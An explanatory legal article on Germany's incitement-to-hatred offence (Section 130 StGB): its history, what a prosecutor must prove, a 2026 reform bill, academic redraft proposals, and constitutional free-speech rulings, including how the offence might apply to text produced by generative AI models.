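# Germany's offence of incitement to hatred and its possible extension to AI-generated content

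## The offence and how it came to be

Section 130 of the German Criminal Code (Strafgesetzbuch, or StGB) makes incitement to hatred a crime, known in German as Volksverhetzung (roughly "stirring up the people"). The basic offence, in the first paragraph, covers inciting hatred against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group or some other part of the population, and calling for violence or arbitrary measures against its members. It also covers abuse so severe that it denies them their equal worth as human beings, which lawyers call an attack on human dignity. The penalty is three months to five years in prison. The second paragraph punishes the dissemination of hateful content (passing it on to a circle of people that the sender can no longer control) and making it available to the public, for instance on an open website. Three further paragraphs make it an offence to approve of, deny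 or play down the Nazi genocide, to glorify Nazi rule and, since 2022, to deny certain other international crimes. Several paragraphs contain a public peace clause, which requires that the act be capable of disturbing the public peace.

German courts have convicted only human beings under this provision, either for something they said, wrote, painted or posted, or for passing on what someone else had composed. Generative models, which are programs that compose new text, images, sound or video on request, do not fit that pattern. No person wrote the sentences they produce, and the party that delivers those sentences to users may be a company, which German criminal law cannot convict. Whether the offence covers such cases, and whether it should, depends partly on what legislators meant it to punish. They developed it in stages, usually after a scandal had exposed a gap in the existing law.

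### From class struggle to antisemitism

Section 130 of the German criminal code is older than the offence of incitement to hatred that it now contains. In the code that the German Empire adopted in 1871, it set a maximum of two years in prison for publicly inciting "different classes of the population" to violence against each other in a way that endangered the public peace. The provision arose from fear of social revolution, and prosecutors used it against socialist speakers and newspapers. Lawyers knew it as the ban on inciting class struggle. Bismarck's government wanted a broader version that would also protect marriage, the family and property from verbal attack. The Reichstag refused in 1876, with critics deriding the proposal as a "rubber paragraph" that a prosecutor could stretch over almost anything, and it refused a similar plan in 1895. Critics have complained about Section 130's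 elastic wording ever since.

The old text could in principle also be applied to antisemitic agitators, because courts were prepared to treat Jews as a "class" of the population. But it required incitement to violence, so it did not cover most of them, such as speakers who called for boycott or expulsion or only expressed contempt for Jews. The law of insult remained, but it protects the honour of individuals and normally depends on a complaint from the person insulted. It was therefore poorly suited to speech against millions of people, most of whom were dead after 1945.

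The Federal Republic inherited this law, and its weakness became clear within months. In November 1949 Wolfgang Hedler, a member of the first Bundestag for the small conservative Deutsche Partei, told an audience in Holstein that opinions could differ on whether gassing had been the right way to deal with the Jews. A court acquitted him in February 1950. The Social Democrats (SPD) responded with a bill against "the enemies of democracy", and later that year the government proposed a new Section 130 as part of a large reform of the law on political crimes. Neither attempt produced an incitement offence. In 1951, with the Korean War under way, parliament passed the parts of the reform that dealt with treason and threats to the state, but left incitement for later. Hedler was convicted of insult at a second trial that year, which made the matter somewhat less urgent.

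In 1957 Friedrich Nieland, a Hamburg timber merchant, published a pamphlet that blamed "international Jewry" for Germany's wars and called the murder of six million Jews a lie. He posted copies to ministers and members of parliament. The regional court in Hamburg declined to open a trial, reasoning that Nieland had attacked "international Jewry" and not the Jewish people as such, and in January 1959 the higher court let that decision stand. After an outcry in Germany and abroad, the federal government quickly produced a bill that would have punished incitement to hatred against national, racial, religious and ethnic groups. The bill dropped the old requirement that the speaker incite violence.

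### The argument of 1959 and the law of 1960

Almost nobody in the Bundestag defended Nieland, but members disagreed over whether a new criminal offence was the right response. Supporters of the bill argued that existing law left a gap. The insult provisions protected individual honour and the class-struggle provision covered incitement to violence, so neither applied to agitation against a whole group that stopped short of calling for violence. Supporters also argued that the persecution of the Jews had begun with years of speech that made them seem less than fellow citizens, and that a state that waited for a call to violence would step in too late.

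The most awkward objection for the supporters was that a list of racial and religious groups, however neutrally worded, would work as a special law for Jews. It would single them out once more, this time as a protected class, and give antisemites a new grievance about privilege. Other critics again objected that the wording was too elastic, since "hatred" is an emotion and a court might find it in any sharp political polemic. Some thought that the Hamburg judges were the real problem and that new wording would not make unwilling judges apply the law. By December 1959 the bill had stalled.

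On the night of 24 December 1959, two young members of the far-right Deutsche Reichspartei daubed the Cologne synagogue with swastikas and a demand that Jews get out. The community had rededicated the building only three months before. Imitators followed all over the country, and the government counted 470 antisemitic and Nazi incidents by the end of January. A court imprisoned the two men under existing law, but after the affair parliament, which had been unable to agree on the bill, could no longer be seen to drop it.

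The version that passed in 1960 dealt with the objections by replacing the list of groups with "parts of the population", which could mean Jews but equally Catholics, refugees or trade unionists. To keep the broader wording from covering ordinary political abuse, the legislators required that every form of the offence be capable of disturbing the public peace and attack the human dignity of others. The new Section 130 covered incitement to hatred, calls for violent or arbitrary measures, and insult, malicious contempt or defamation. The minimum penalty was three months in prison.

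The two conditions that prosecutors and defence lawyers still argue about began as concessions in a political compromise. Since then, parliament has changed the section mostly by undoing parts of that compromise.

### Sixty years of additions

In 1973 the Bundestag made the first addition, a separate offence in Section 131 for written and recorded material that incited racial hatred, with a maximum sentence of one year. It had neither the public peace clause nor the dignity condition, on the reasoning that circulating hateful material is dangerous even if it can't be linked to a particular disturbance. In 1994 parliament moved this offence into Section 130, where it became paragraph 2, and raised the maximum to three years. Paragraph 2 matters most for generated text because it applies to content and to what people do with it.

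The law took longer to cover Holocaust denial. A 1985 reform made it easier to prosecute denial as an insult to people the Nazis had persecuted, in many cases without a complaint from a victim. In 1991 Günter Deckert, chairman of the far-right NPD, hosted a lecture by Fred Leuchter, an American who maintained that the gas chambers at Auschwitz could not have worked. Deckert translated the lecture for the audience and added approving commentary. A Mannheim court convicted him of incitement, but the Federal Court of Justice set the judgment aside in March 1994. It held that merely disputing the gas chambers was not yet an attack on human dignity, and that the trial court would have to establish something more, such as that the speaker identified with Nazi racial ideology. The ruling was a defensible reading of the 1960 text, but it was politically untenable so soon after the deadly arson attacks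 on Turkish families in Mölln and Solingen.

The Bundestag responded the same year by adding paragraph 3, which punishes publicly approving of, denying or playing down the Nazi genocide with up to five years in prison if the statement is capable of disturbing the public peace. Paragraph 3 has no dignity condition. Parliament also removed that condition from incitement to hatred and calls for violence, so since 1994 it has applied, within paragraph 1, only to insult, malicious contempt and defamation.

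Neo-Nazi marches prompted the addition of paragraph 4 in 2005. Thousands of neo-Nazis marched every August in Wunsiedel, the small Bavarian town where Hitler's deputy, Rudolf Hess, was buried. The NPD had also announced a march in Berlin for 8 May 2005, the sixtieth anniversary of the German surrender, on a route close to the new Holocaust memorial. Marchers could honour Hess without mentioning the genocide, so paragraph 3 did not cover them. Paragraph 4 punishes those who publicly approve of, glorify or justify Nazi tyranny and thereby disturb the public peace in a way that violates the dignity of the victims. The conduct must actually disturb the peace, not just be capable of doing so. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the paragraph in 2009.

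Earlier pressure for change had come from inside Germany, but the next two changes came from the EU. In November 2008 EU governments adopted Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA on racism and xenophobia, which sets a common minimum for member states' criminal law. Each state must punish public incitement to violence or hatred against a group, or a member of a group, defined by race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin, as well as the public distribution of material containing such incitement. States must also criminalise condoning, denying or grossly trivialising genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, at least where the statement is likely to incite violence or hatred. They may limit these offences to conduct that is likely to disturb public order or that is threatening, abusive or insulting, an option that suited Germany because of its public peace clause.

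The Framework Decision also requires member states to be able to hold a legal person liable when someone in a leading position commits one of these offences for its benefit, or when poor supervision by such a person makes the offence possible. This requirement attracted little attention at the time but bears directly on AI companies. The sanction can be a non-criminal fine. Germany has no corporate criminal liability and uses the corporate fine under its Regulatory Offences Act (OWiG) instead.

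Germany implemented the Framework Decision in March 2011 with a short amendment. It added to paragraph 1 the list of national, racial, religious and ethnic groups that parliament had struck from the bill half a century earlier, next to the 1960 wording "parts of the population". It also clarified that the target can be a single person, if the attacker singles them out as a member of such a group. The government did not change the law on denying crimes other than those of the Nazis, because it considered the existing paragraphs sufficient. The European Commission disagreed and opened infringement proceedings in December 2021. A year later Germany had a new paragraph 5, which punishes approving of, denying or grossly trivialising genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes where the statement is capable of inciting hatred or violence and of disturbing the public peace. The coalition attached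 it to a bill on the federal criminal register, and the Bundestag passed it late in the evening with little debate. Critics objected to this procedure. They also objected to the substance, because Russia's war in Ukraine was producing new and disputed allegations of war crimes every week and no court had yet ruled on most of them.

Another change, which no scandal prompted, replaced the word "writings" in paragraph 2 with "content" in January 2021. The code already defined "writings" to include recordings, images and data storage. The definition of "content" also includes anything transmitted by information or communication technology, whether or not it is stored. Parliament was thinking of livestreams and messaging services, but the definition does not require a human being to have composed the content.

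### The bill of 30 September 2026

The latest proposal to change Section 130 is a small part of a bill that mostly concerns violence against police officers, rescue crews, medical staff and local politicians. The federal cabinet approved the bill, which is meant to strengthen "the criminal law protection of the community", on 30 September 2026. *Kabinettsbeschluss* (2026), in the medical journal Deutsches Ärzteblatt, described it as a law against attacks on emergency workers. *Umstritten* (Nichau, 2026), a private blogger's post based on all 33 pages of the bill, identified two changes to Section 130. The maximum penalty under paragraph 2 would rise from three years to five, and a new paragraph 9 would let courts bar offenders sentenced to at least one year in prison from holding public office and standing for election. *Strafrechtsverschärfung* (Rath, 2026), in the newspaper taz, reported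 the same one-year threshold.

The second change, paragraph 9, would let courts bar people convicted under Section 130 from standing for election for two to five years. Anyone sentenced to a year or more for a *Verbrechen*, a serious crime with a minimum sentence of at least one year, automatically loses the right to hold office and to stand for election. The Bundestag's *Entzug des passiven Wahlrechts* explains that a conviction under Section 130 has no such effect because it is a lesser offence. For lesser offences, a court can take eligibility away only where a statute specially permits it, as paragraph 9 would. The offender would keep the right to vote. Nichau points out a harsher side effect under the law on political parties, which is that someone who has lost eligibility by court order cannot be a party member for that period either.

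The threshold for losing eligibility changed as the plan developed. According to Nichau, the coalition agreement of April 2025 between the Christian Democrats and the SPD envisaged the loss of eligibility only after several convictions. The first draft, the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafgesetzbuches* (2026), followed on 30 December 2025 and required only a single conviction with a sentence of six months. The justice ministry took that figure and the form of the clause from the existing provision on terrorist organisations. The campaign group Campact had earlier asked for the same thing in *§130 StGB (Volksverhetzung)* (2024), a proposal it entered in the parliamentary lobby register in June 2024. After lawyers', journalists' and trade union associations commented on the draft, the cabinet version raised the required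 sentence to one year but still required only one conviction.

The ministry's reasons for the two changes are not equally strong. It defends the electoral clause by arguing that people who threaten the public peace with hateful agitation would damage public trust in elected bodies if they held office. It also stresses that the court decides case by case, can limit the order to one of the two capacities, and can take earlier convictions into account. It justifies the higher maximum by citing a sharp rise in politically motivated incitement cases and the wide reach and "potential for escalation" of what paragraph 2 covers. These are reasons to think the offence serious, but they are not evidence that judges have been constrained by the three-year limit or that a five-year limit would deter anyone.

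Opposition has concentrated on the electoral clause. The German Bar Association, DAV (2026), objected to the December draft on constitutional and policy grounds and considered the loss of political rights inappropriate. The Kriminalpolitischer Kreis, in its *Stellungnahme zu dem „Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafgesetzbuches“* (2026), called the package's declared aim purely symbolic, but was referring to the heavier penalties for attacks on people who serve the public. The sharpest political attack came from Gunnar Schupelius, a columnist for the news site NIUS, who described the bill as an intrusion on a basic right that targets the AfD, the far-right party in the Bundestag. Faktenfackel, in *NIUS-Kommentar zum Wahlrechtsentzug bei Volksverhetzung*, rated the column misleading, noting that the bar is at the court's discretion and lasts between two and five years. The AfD already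 had its own bill, announced on 24 September in the Bundestag's *AfD will richterliche Aberkennung des Wahlrechts abschaffen* (2026), which would abolish the power of courts to take electoral rights away.

Doubling the threshold partly addresses the concern, because a sentence of a year or more requires a grave case or a long criminal record. Nichau expects the clause to affect hardly anyone. The objection in principle remains that voters, not criminal judges, should decide whether a convicted agitator sits in parliament.

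As of early October 2026, the Bundestag had not yet debated or voted on the bill. A separate proposal from the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, is also before parliament. It would add a new form of the offence, denial of Israel's right to exist, according to the Bundestag's *Bundesrat will Leugnung von Israels Existenzrecht bestrafen* (2026).

The cabinet bill leaves the definition of Volksverhetzung unchanged and creates no rule for generated content. Its electoral clause requires a prison sentence, so it could never apply to a company. The bill's higher maximum penalty would apply to anyone who disseminates hateful content under paragraph 2, including a user who posts text generated by a model.

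### Generative models

A generative model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text, images or recordings and uses them to produce something new. When a user types a request, say for a poem or a campaign leaflet, the model computes its output piece by piece, based on the request and what it has produced so far. Chance usually plays a part, so the same request can lead to different outputs, and normally no employee of the provider (the company or person that releases the model or runs a service built on it) has read the text before the user does. Providers try to prevent certain outputs through safeguards. They train the model to decline some requests, filter requests and outputs, and monitor accounts for abuse. How much control they keep depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the provider's own computers, so the provider can quickly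 change its filters, block a user or switch the service off. An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download and run on their own machine. The person who downloads it can leave out the filters and retrain the model until it no longer declines requests. The provider cannot recall that copy and will probably never learn what it produces.

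## What a prosecutor must prove

Section 130 sets no condition on how a text is produced, so a case about AI-generated text would have to meet the same requirements as one about a leaflet or a speech. Its first five paragraphs define the offences. Paragraphs 6 to 8 extend some of them, make certain attempts punishable and add an exemption for art, research and similar purposes.

| Paragraph | Conduct | Public peace | Penalty |
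| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Inciting hatred, calling for violent or arbitrary measures, or attacking human dignity through abuse | Must be capable of disturbing it | Three months to five years in prison |
| 2 | Disseminating such content, making it available to the public, giving it to a minor, or producing or obtaining it for one of those purposes | No condition | Up to three years, or a fine |
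| 3 | Approving of, denying or playing down the Nazi genocide, publicly or at a meeting | Must be capable of disturbing it | Up to five years, or a fine |
| 4 | Approving of, glorifying or justifying Nazi rule, publicly or at a meeting | Must actually disturb it | Up to three years, or a fine |
| 5 | Approving of, denying or grossly trivialising other international crimes, publicly or at a meeting | Must be capable of disturbing it | Up to three years, or a fine |

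Only paragraph 1 sets a minimum prison term and does not mention a fine. A court can still impose a fine, because under Section 47 of the code judges are to avoid prison terms of less than six months unless they consider prison indispensable. The three-month minimum then becomes a minimum fine of 90 daily rates, each based on what the offender earns in a day.

### Paragraph 1: a person's own agitation

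The prosecutor must first identify a target, which can be a protected group or an individual whom the speaker attacks for belonging to one. The broadest category is "part of the population". Parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestags) defined this in *Volksverhetzung* (2009) as a group living in Germany that shares a feature setting it apart from everyone else, such as religion, political conviction, occupation or economic situation. The group must be too large for anyone to keep track of its members individually, but it need not consist of German citizens or be especially vulnerable.

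That definition fits minorities better than majorities, because it is hard to say what sets "the Germans" apart from the rest of Germany's population. A bill introduced in the Bundestag in 2018 would have made a group's size relative to the whole population irrelevant, but it did not become law.

The prosecutor must also prove the prohibited conduct. Courts understand incitement to hatred as appealing to people's feelings in order to create or strengthen hostility that goes beyond rejection or contempt. An argument for less immigration does not meet that test merely because immigrants find it offensive. Calls for "violent or arbitrary measures" include calls for unjust treatment that stops short of violence. One court convicted a former chairman of the far-right party Die Rechte over an online call to boycott Jewish organisations, and the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) let the conviction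 stand in *1 BvR 479/20*.

Paragraph 1 also covers insult, malicious contempt and defamation, but for these the prosecutor must prove an attack on human dignity, which incitement to hatred does not require. Calling a group lazy or stupid is normally not enough. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, looks for contempt of the group members' right to live in the German community, as in BGH (2018).

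The act must also be capable of disturbing the public peace, which courts traditionally describe as a state of general legal security in which people feel they can live undisturbed. The prosecutor does not have to prove that a disturbance took place. Hoven and Witting (2024), two criminal lawyers at Leipzig University, point out in *Antisemitische Volksverhetzung* that a court also has no empirical way to check whether one was likely. They conclude that the clause mostly gives judges room for a value judgement. In the cases they studied, it limited liability only by requiring that the statement could reach the public and that the group had members in Germany at whom the hostility was also directed.

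The first of these limits is met if, in the circumstances, a wider public can be expected to hear of the attack. The Federal Court of Justice accepted in 1987 that a letter to a newspaper's editors can be enough, as can a message to a victim who will probably go public out of outrage. In a Hamburg case from the early 1980s, the court found it sufficient that a railway ticket clerk had shouted at an Algerian man that foreigners should be murdered as the Jews had been.

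The clause also once helped to bring foreign websites within German law. In BGH's *Verbreitung der Auschwitzlüge im Internet* (2000), an Australian citizen born in Germany had put Holocaust denial on a foreign server. The court held that German law applied if the texts were accessible to internet users in Germany and capable of disturbing the peace there. Another panel of the same court rejected this reasoning in 2016, in a case about a speech in Switzerland. Parliament responded with a rule, in force since January 2021, for people who disseminate hateful content from abroad. According to the official translation, Gesetze im Internet's *German Criminal Code*, the rule applies only if the offender is a German national or has their livelihood in Germany. The content must also be perceivable in Germany and capable of disturbing the public peace, which paragraph 2 does not require for acts inside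 the country.

Finally, the prosecutor must prove intent, because negligence never suffices under Section 130. Conditional intent, the lowest form, is enough for most elements. It means that the accused saw a result as possible and accepted it. Some terms in paragraph 1 require more. Malicious contempt requires a hostile motive, and incitement is usually defined to include the aim of stirring up hostility. It is therefore hard to commit the paragraph 1 offence through carelessness about what somebody else might say.

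### Paragraph 2: handling content

Paragraph 1 requires the offender to make a statement of their own, while paragraph 2 covers what a person does with hateful content, whoever composed it. A bookseller who stocks a racist pamphlet for sale can commit the offence under paragraph 2 without agreeing with it. If offenders adopt the content as their own and the other conditions of paragraph 1 are met, that paragraph applies instead of paragraph 2. Under paragraph 2, the content must incite hatred, call for violent or arbitrary measures, or attack human dignity through abuse, much as in paragraph 1.

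Because paragraph 2 contains no public peace clause, most commentators conclude that it also protects groups living abroad. Prosecutors do not always notice this difference from paragraph 1. When prosecutors in Kassel declined to investigate a large painting with antisemitic imagery at the art exhibition documenta 15, they argued that the artists had made it in Asia in 2002 and probably had not aimed it at Jews in Germany. Hoven and Witting note that this argument applies to paragraph 1 and that the prosecutors did not examine paragraph 2. They found the same confusion in other files. One cause may be that many lawyers think both paragraphs protect the public peace, and so apply the clause to paragraph 2 even though its text does not contain it.

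The most common form of the offence is dissemination. The recipients must form a group too large or too loosely defined for the sender to control, though it need not be the general public. Even a message to one person can count, whether or not that person forwards it, if the sender wants them to pass it on to such a group or expects that they will because of the particular circumstances. Lawyers call this chain dissemination. The Federal Court of Justice has left open whether conditional intent is enough here or whether the sender must have wanted the content to spread.

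This leaves a lot of room for interpretation in cases about private chat groups, as decisions about police officers' chats show. One member of a special unit received a penal order (a conviction without trial unless the accused objects) for sharing hateful content in a group of 14, and he objected. Berlin prosecutors suspected incitement in a group of 12, while prosecutors in Münster dropped a case about a group of 21 because it was not public enough. The regional court in Frankfurt refused to try officers over a group of ten. Group size evidently did not decide these cases. How well the members knew each other might reasonably matter more, but the outcomes are difficult to predict on any theory.

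Paragraph 2 makes it an offence to offer, give or make accessible such content to "a person under eighteen". One recipient is enough, and the prosecutor does not have to show that the content could spread further. Conditional intent is also sufficient for the recipient's age, so an adult who sends the content while thinking it quite possible that a chat partner is 16 has the necessary intent, but one who never considered the possibility does not.

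Paragraph 2 also applies before anyone has seen the content. It punishes a person who produces, obtains, supplies, stocks, offers, advertises, imports or exports the content to use it in one of the ways just described, or to enable another person to do so. Producing a hateful text is therefore an offence only if the accused was working towards dissemination, publication or delivery to a minor. Conditional intent is not enough. Attempts are punishable only for those later acts and not for production, which is already an early stage.

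In 2021 parliament replaced "writings" with "content", a term that a 2015 amendment had already introduced for broadcasting and online services. In its bill, the government reasoned that the law punishes people for handling a text or film because of what is in it, whatever medium carries it. The newer term still excludes words spoken to someone in the same room, because they are neither stored nor transmitted by technical means.

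### Nazi crimes, other atrocities and the exemption

Courts treat the Holocaust as common knowledge, so under paragraph 3 a prosecutor does not have to prove in each trial that it happened. An accused who sincerely believes the denial can still be convicted if they knew it contradicted established history. The statement must be made publicly or at a meeting, so paragraph 3 does not cover a denial at a private dinner.

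Holocaust denial is often part of a larger story about secret Jewish power, which no provision of the code specifically names. According to an article in *JUSTICE*, the magazine of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, such a story can fall under paragraph 1 if it reinforces resentment and at least implicitly incites violence. It often appears alongside a denial that falls under paragraph 3. Cases that mix claims of fact with opinion are harder, and according to the article, courts treat the mixture as opinion when in doubt.

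Paragraph 4 is narrower than its subject suggests because it requires an actual disturbance of the peace. Paragraph 5, on other international crimes, sets even more conditions. The crime must have targeted one of the groups that paragraph 1 protects, or a person for belonging to one, and the statement must be capable of both inciting hatred or violence against such people and disturbing the peace. Trivialisation counts only if it is gross. Disputing the death toll of an airstrike in an ongoing war would rarely meet all these conditions, although the critics of 2022 were right that the wording does not require a court to have established that the crime took place.

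Paragraph 6 applies the rules on handling content to all of this material. Someone who sends a denial pamphlet to a minor can therefore be guilty without making a public statement.

Paragraphs 2 to 5 do not apply to acts that serve civic education, art, science, research, teaching, reporting on current or historical events, or similar purposes. This exemption allows a museum to display Nazi propaganda and a newspaper to print an extract from a hateful speech. It depends on the actual purpose, so calling a propaganda website an archive does not exempt it. The exemption does not cover paragraph 1, but a historian who quotes an agitator to explain him is not inciting anyone.

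### Offences that people confuse with Section 130

Public debate often uses Volksverhetzung for any punishable online remark, including many that are legally insults under Section 185 instead. Section 185 protects an individual's honour, and the remark need not involve a group or express hatred. The insulted person normally has to file a complaint. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or two if the insult is public.

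Section 188 raises the maximum sentence for insulting politicians to three years. The insult must be made publicly, at a meeting or in disseminated content. It must also relate to the politician's public role and be capable of making their public work considerably more difficult. This provision has drawn much of the anger about speech prosecutions. *§ 188 StGB* (Kubiciel, 2026), a lecture by the Augsburg criminal law professor Michael Kubiciel, quotes an AfD motion that says the provision turns politicians into a "privileged class". The criticism has also reached the political mainstream. In June 2026, Die Zeit reported that justice ministers wanted to keep the heavier penalty only for insults to local politicians (Koedel, 2026, *Justizminister wollen Paragraf zur Politikerbeleidigung einschränken*). That change would leave Section 130 as it is.

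Section 192a contains the offence most similar to incitement under Section 130. Parliament added it in 2021 to cover hateful letters and emails that reach members of the group they attack. Such messages are usually too private for Section 130 and may be too general for the law of insult. The prosecutor must prove that the content is capable of attacking human dignity by abusing a group or one of its members, and that the sender let it reach someone who belongs to one of the listed groups and had not asked for it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The list includes groups defined by disability, sexual orientation or world view, which Section 130 protects only under the general heading of "parts of the population".

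Section 86a concerns the symbols of banned and Nazi organisations. These include flags, badges, uniforms, slogans and greetings, and anything similar enough to be mistaken for them, according to the text reproduced by the bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. The prosecutor does not need to identify a target group or a hateful message, so a swastika on a public profile can be an offence even without any text. Section 86a does not cover a racist essay that contains none of these symbols.

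### The same statement in four situations

Suppose a man calls a religious minority in Germany less than human and urges people to drive its members from their homes by force. The statement incites hatred, calls for violence and attacks human dignity, but whether he commits an offence depends on what he does with it.

A man who makes a statement inciting hatred to his wife at the kitchen table does not commit the offence. He has no reason to expect that the public will hear of it, so paragraph 1 of section 130 does not apply, and spoken words are not content under paragraph 2. If he instead typed the statement in order to post it the next morning, he would be producing content for dissemination and would commit an offence under paragraph 2 before anyone else had read it. Without the later post, however, a prosecutor would struggle to prove his purpose.

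Sending it to one adult friend is usually not punishable under Section 130 either. The text now counts as content, but a single trusted recipient is not a group the sender cannot control. The result changes if he sends it to someone who runs a large channel, expecting them to share it. If the recipient belongs to the minority and did not ask for the message, he is probably guilty under Section 192a instead.

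If the recipient is 15 and the sender knows this, or thinks it likely and does not care, the sender has committed the offence under paragraph 2. This is true even if the teenager deletes the message at once and never mentions it to anyone.

A person who posts text inciting hatred on an open profile falls under paragraph 1 of Section 130, which carries a minimum of three months in prison. Someone who only reposts another person's text, without adopting it as their own, faces the lower penalty of paragraph 2. A reporter who shows the post in an article about extremism can rely on the exemption for reporting.

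### Hoven and Witting's proposal

Hoven and Witting would redraft most of this. They base their proposal on more than 300 incitement files from 2016 to 2021, collected from seven prosecution offices across Germany in a three-year project funded by the justice ministry. The researchers chose the offices for variety and did not draw a random sample, so the files show how prosecutors get the law wrong but not how often. Hoven and Witting also use recent cases from the press.

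Many of the proceedings ended without charges even though the file contained plainly hateful content, partly because of the statute itself. One commenter wrote under a photograph of a refugee boat off Italy that "they" should be shot. The prosecutors saw no attack on a part of the German population. Paragraph 2 would not have covered the comment either, since people on a boat in the Mediterranean are not part of that population, and "refugees" are not a national, racial, religious or ethnic group. Had the comment mentioned Muslim refugees, paragraph 2 might have covered it as an attack on a religious group. A paper discussing the case finds no good reason for that distinction, and there does not seem to be one.

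Prosecutors have also dropped cases because they misread what was said. One closed a case about a post that told readers to look at who was poisoning their wells, because the post did not name Jews, even though Jews have for centuries been accused of poisoning wells. In another case, a far-right party official shouted antisemitic abuse at journalists who were not Jewish. Prosecutors twice dropped the case, reasoning that journalists are not a protected group, and recognised only after public pressure that the abuse was directed at Jews.

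The draft would delete the public peace clause from paragraph 1. The prosecutor would instead have to prove that the act could bring the statement, directly or indirectly, to the notice of a circle of people that nobody can oversee or control. Paragraph 2 would use the same test. The list of groups would drop the word "racial", add disability, sexual orientation and gender identity, and end with "or a comparable characteristic", which is meant to cover refugees wherever they are. Approving of or threatening violence against a group would be expressly punishable. For abuse that stops short of incitement, the prosecutor would have to prove that the abuse was contemptuous of human beings, "in particular" in an antisemitic, racist or sexist way, rather than that it attacked human dignity. Naming antisemitism is meant to make prosecutors look harder for coded forms of it. The penalties and the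 rules on minors and on production would stay the same.

A proposal to delete the public peace clause rests mainly on the claim that the clause is unnecessary. Its proponents cannot think of a statement that really incites hatred yet is too trivial to endanger the peace. They also relied on a proposed EU directive on violence against women, which would have required states to punish online incitement without the option of a public order condition. That argument has since lost its force, because the version the EU adopted in 2024 restored the option.

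The main disagreement is about what the offence protects. Hoven and Witting, drawing partly on the Constitutional Court, regard it as early protection for the lives, bodies and freedom of the people under attack. Kubiciel, in an expert opinion for the Bundestag on a different bill, says paragraphs 1 and 2 protect the domestic public peace and, in addition, the rights of the people attacked. On his view, it makes sense to exclude hatred that concerns only people abroad, and the public peace clause is a natural way to do so. Hoven and Witting reply that this distinction fails in practice, because hatred of Jews in Israel or of refugees at sea also endangers members of those groups in Germany. They cite the aftermath of the Hamas attack of October 2023, which is a serious example, but one episode does not establish how regularly this happens.

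Their stronger argument is about clarity. A test based on who could have received a message is easier to apply than one based on the peace of the whole country, and it would have given the prosecutors in the police chat cases a common question to answer. They admit it would still leave room for judgement. They say less about the vagueness they would add elsewhere. "Comparable characteristic" and "contemptuous of human beings" are not obviously more precise than the words they would replace. Hoven (2025), in *Antisemitische Äußerungen als Gegenstand des Strafrechts*, was herself cautious about later bills against antisemitic speech, though she found their aims understandable in principle. Parliament has not taken up the redraft.

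## How courts reconcile the offence with free speech

Article 5 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, gives everyone the right to express and spread opinions freely. *Treatment of Hate Speech in German Constitutional Law (Part I)* calls it the constitution's most important provision on communication.

Article 5(2) of Germany's Basic Law lets parliament limit free speech through "general laws", and through rules that protect young people and personal honour. A general law is, roughly, one that does not target a particular opinion. A ban on blocking motorways is general even when it stops a protest, because it applies to anyone who blocks the road for any reason.

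Paragraphs 1 and 2 of Section 130 can meet this standard, since people of any political persuasion can incite hatred. Paragraphs 3 and 4 are harder to defend because they single out statements about Nazi crimes and Nazi rule. Someone who praises Stalin's camps in the same words commits neither offence. The Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) has dealt with the problem in stages, starting with the easier case of Holocaust denial.

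### Proven falsehoods: the 1994 ruling

In 1991 a Bavarian branch of the NPD invited the British Holocaust denier David Irving to speak in Munich. The city allowed the meeting on condition that the organisers stop anyone from denying or doubting the persecution of the Jews. The party complained that this violated its freedom of opinion, but the Bundesverfassungsgericht rejected the complaint in *1 BvR 23/94* (1994). The case did not involve a conviction, and the judges relied mainly on the law of insult because parliament had not yet passed paragraph 3.

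The judges first distinguish opinions from factual claims. An opinion expresses a person's own position. This definition leaves open whether text that no person wrote can be an opinion. Article 5 protects opinions whether they are sensible or foolish, harmless or dangerous. It protects factual claims only because people need facts to form opinions. A claim that the speaker knows to be false, or that has been proven false, does not help people form opinions, so Article 5 does not protect it. The judges put the denial of the persecution of the Jews in this category, citing eyewitnesses, documents, criminal trials and historical research.

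The judges added two safeguards. Courts must not demand truth so strictly that fear of punishment deters people from lawful speech. If separating fact from judgement would distort a statement's meaning, the whole statement counts as opinion. The NPD would have lost even if its statement had counted as opinion, because an opinion based on proven falsehoods usually has to give way to the rights of the people it injures.

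By contrast, in *Book about war guilt* (1994), decided three months earlier, the Federal Constitutional Court treated as opinion a book's claim that Germany's enemies had forced the Second World War on the country. The judges reasoned that blame for a war is a complex assessment that cannot be reduced to a single fact.

The 1994 argument works well for outright denial of an event as thoroughly documented as the Holocaust, but it does not apply to someone who admits the murders and approves of them, since that person has made no false claim.

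### Wunsiedel: an exception grounded in history

The Federal Constitutional Court examined paragraph 4 of the offence in *1 BvR 2150/08* (2009), usually called the Wunsiedel decision. A lawyer had registered a march in Wunsiedel for August 2005 to commemorate Rudolf Hess, under the motto "His honour meant more to him than freedom". Parliament had written paragraph 4 for such marchers, and the local authority banned the march because it expected them to break the new paragraph. The lawyer lost in every court and died six days before the final decision, which the judges issued anyway.

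The Federal Administrative Court had upheld the ban on the grounds that paragraph 4 is a general law. It reasoned that the paragraph protects public peace and human dignity, which the legal system also protects against other kinds of attack. The Constitutional Court rejected that reasoning. The Humanistische Union, a civil liberties group, described the outcome as surprising after the administrative courts' earlier rulings (*Heß-Aufmarsch in Wunsiedel*, 2016).

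The Constitutional Court treats the protection of a recognised interest as only an indication that a law is general. People with quite different political or religious views must also be able to break the law. A law is less likely to count as general if parliament passed it in response to a current controversy, if it depends on a particular reading of history, or if it protects only a closed group. The ban on insult passes this test. The ban on the symbols of outlawed organisations also passes, because the state can outlaw organisations of any political leaning.

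Paragraph 4 fails the neutrality test because it covers Nazi rule and no other tyranny, and the parliamentary debates show that members had the marches honouring Rudolf Hess in mind. The government could not rely on the honour clause in Article 5 either, because the judges held that laws protecting honour must be equally neutral.

The Federal Constitutional Court upheld paragraph 4 by recognising an exception not found in the text of Article 5. It argued that the founders of the Federal Republic designed its constitution as the opposite of the Nazi state. Praise for Nazi rule, in the court's view, therefore attacks the country's identity and can endanger peace in a way that ordinary rules do not cover. The exception applies only to approval of the Nazi rule of 1933 to 1945 and "cannot be transferred to other conflicts".

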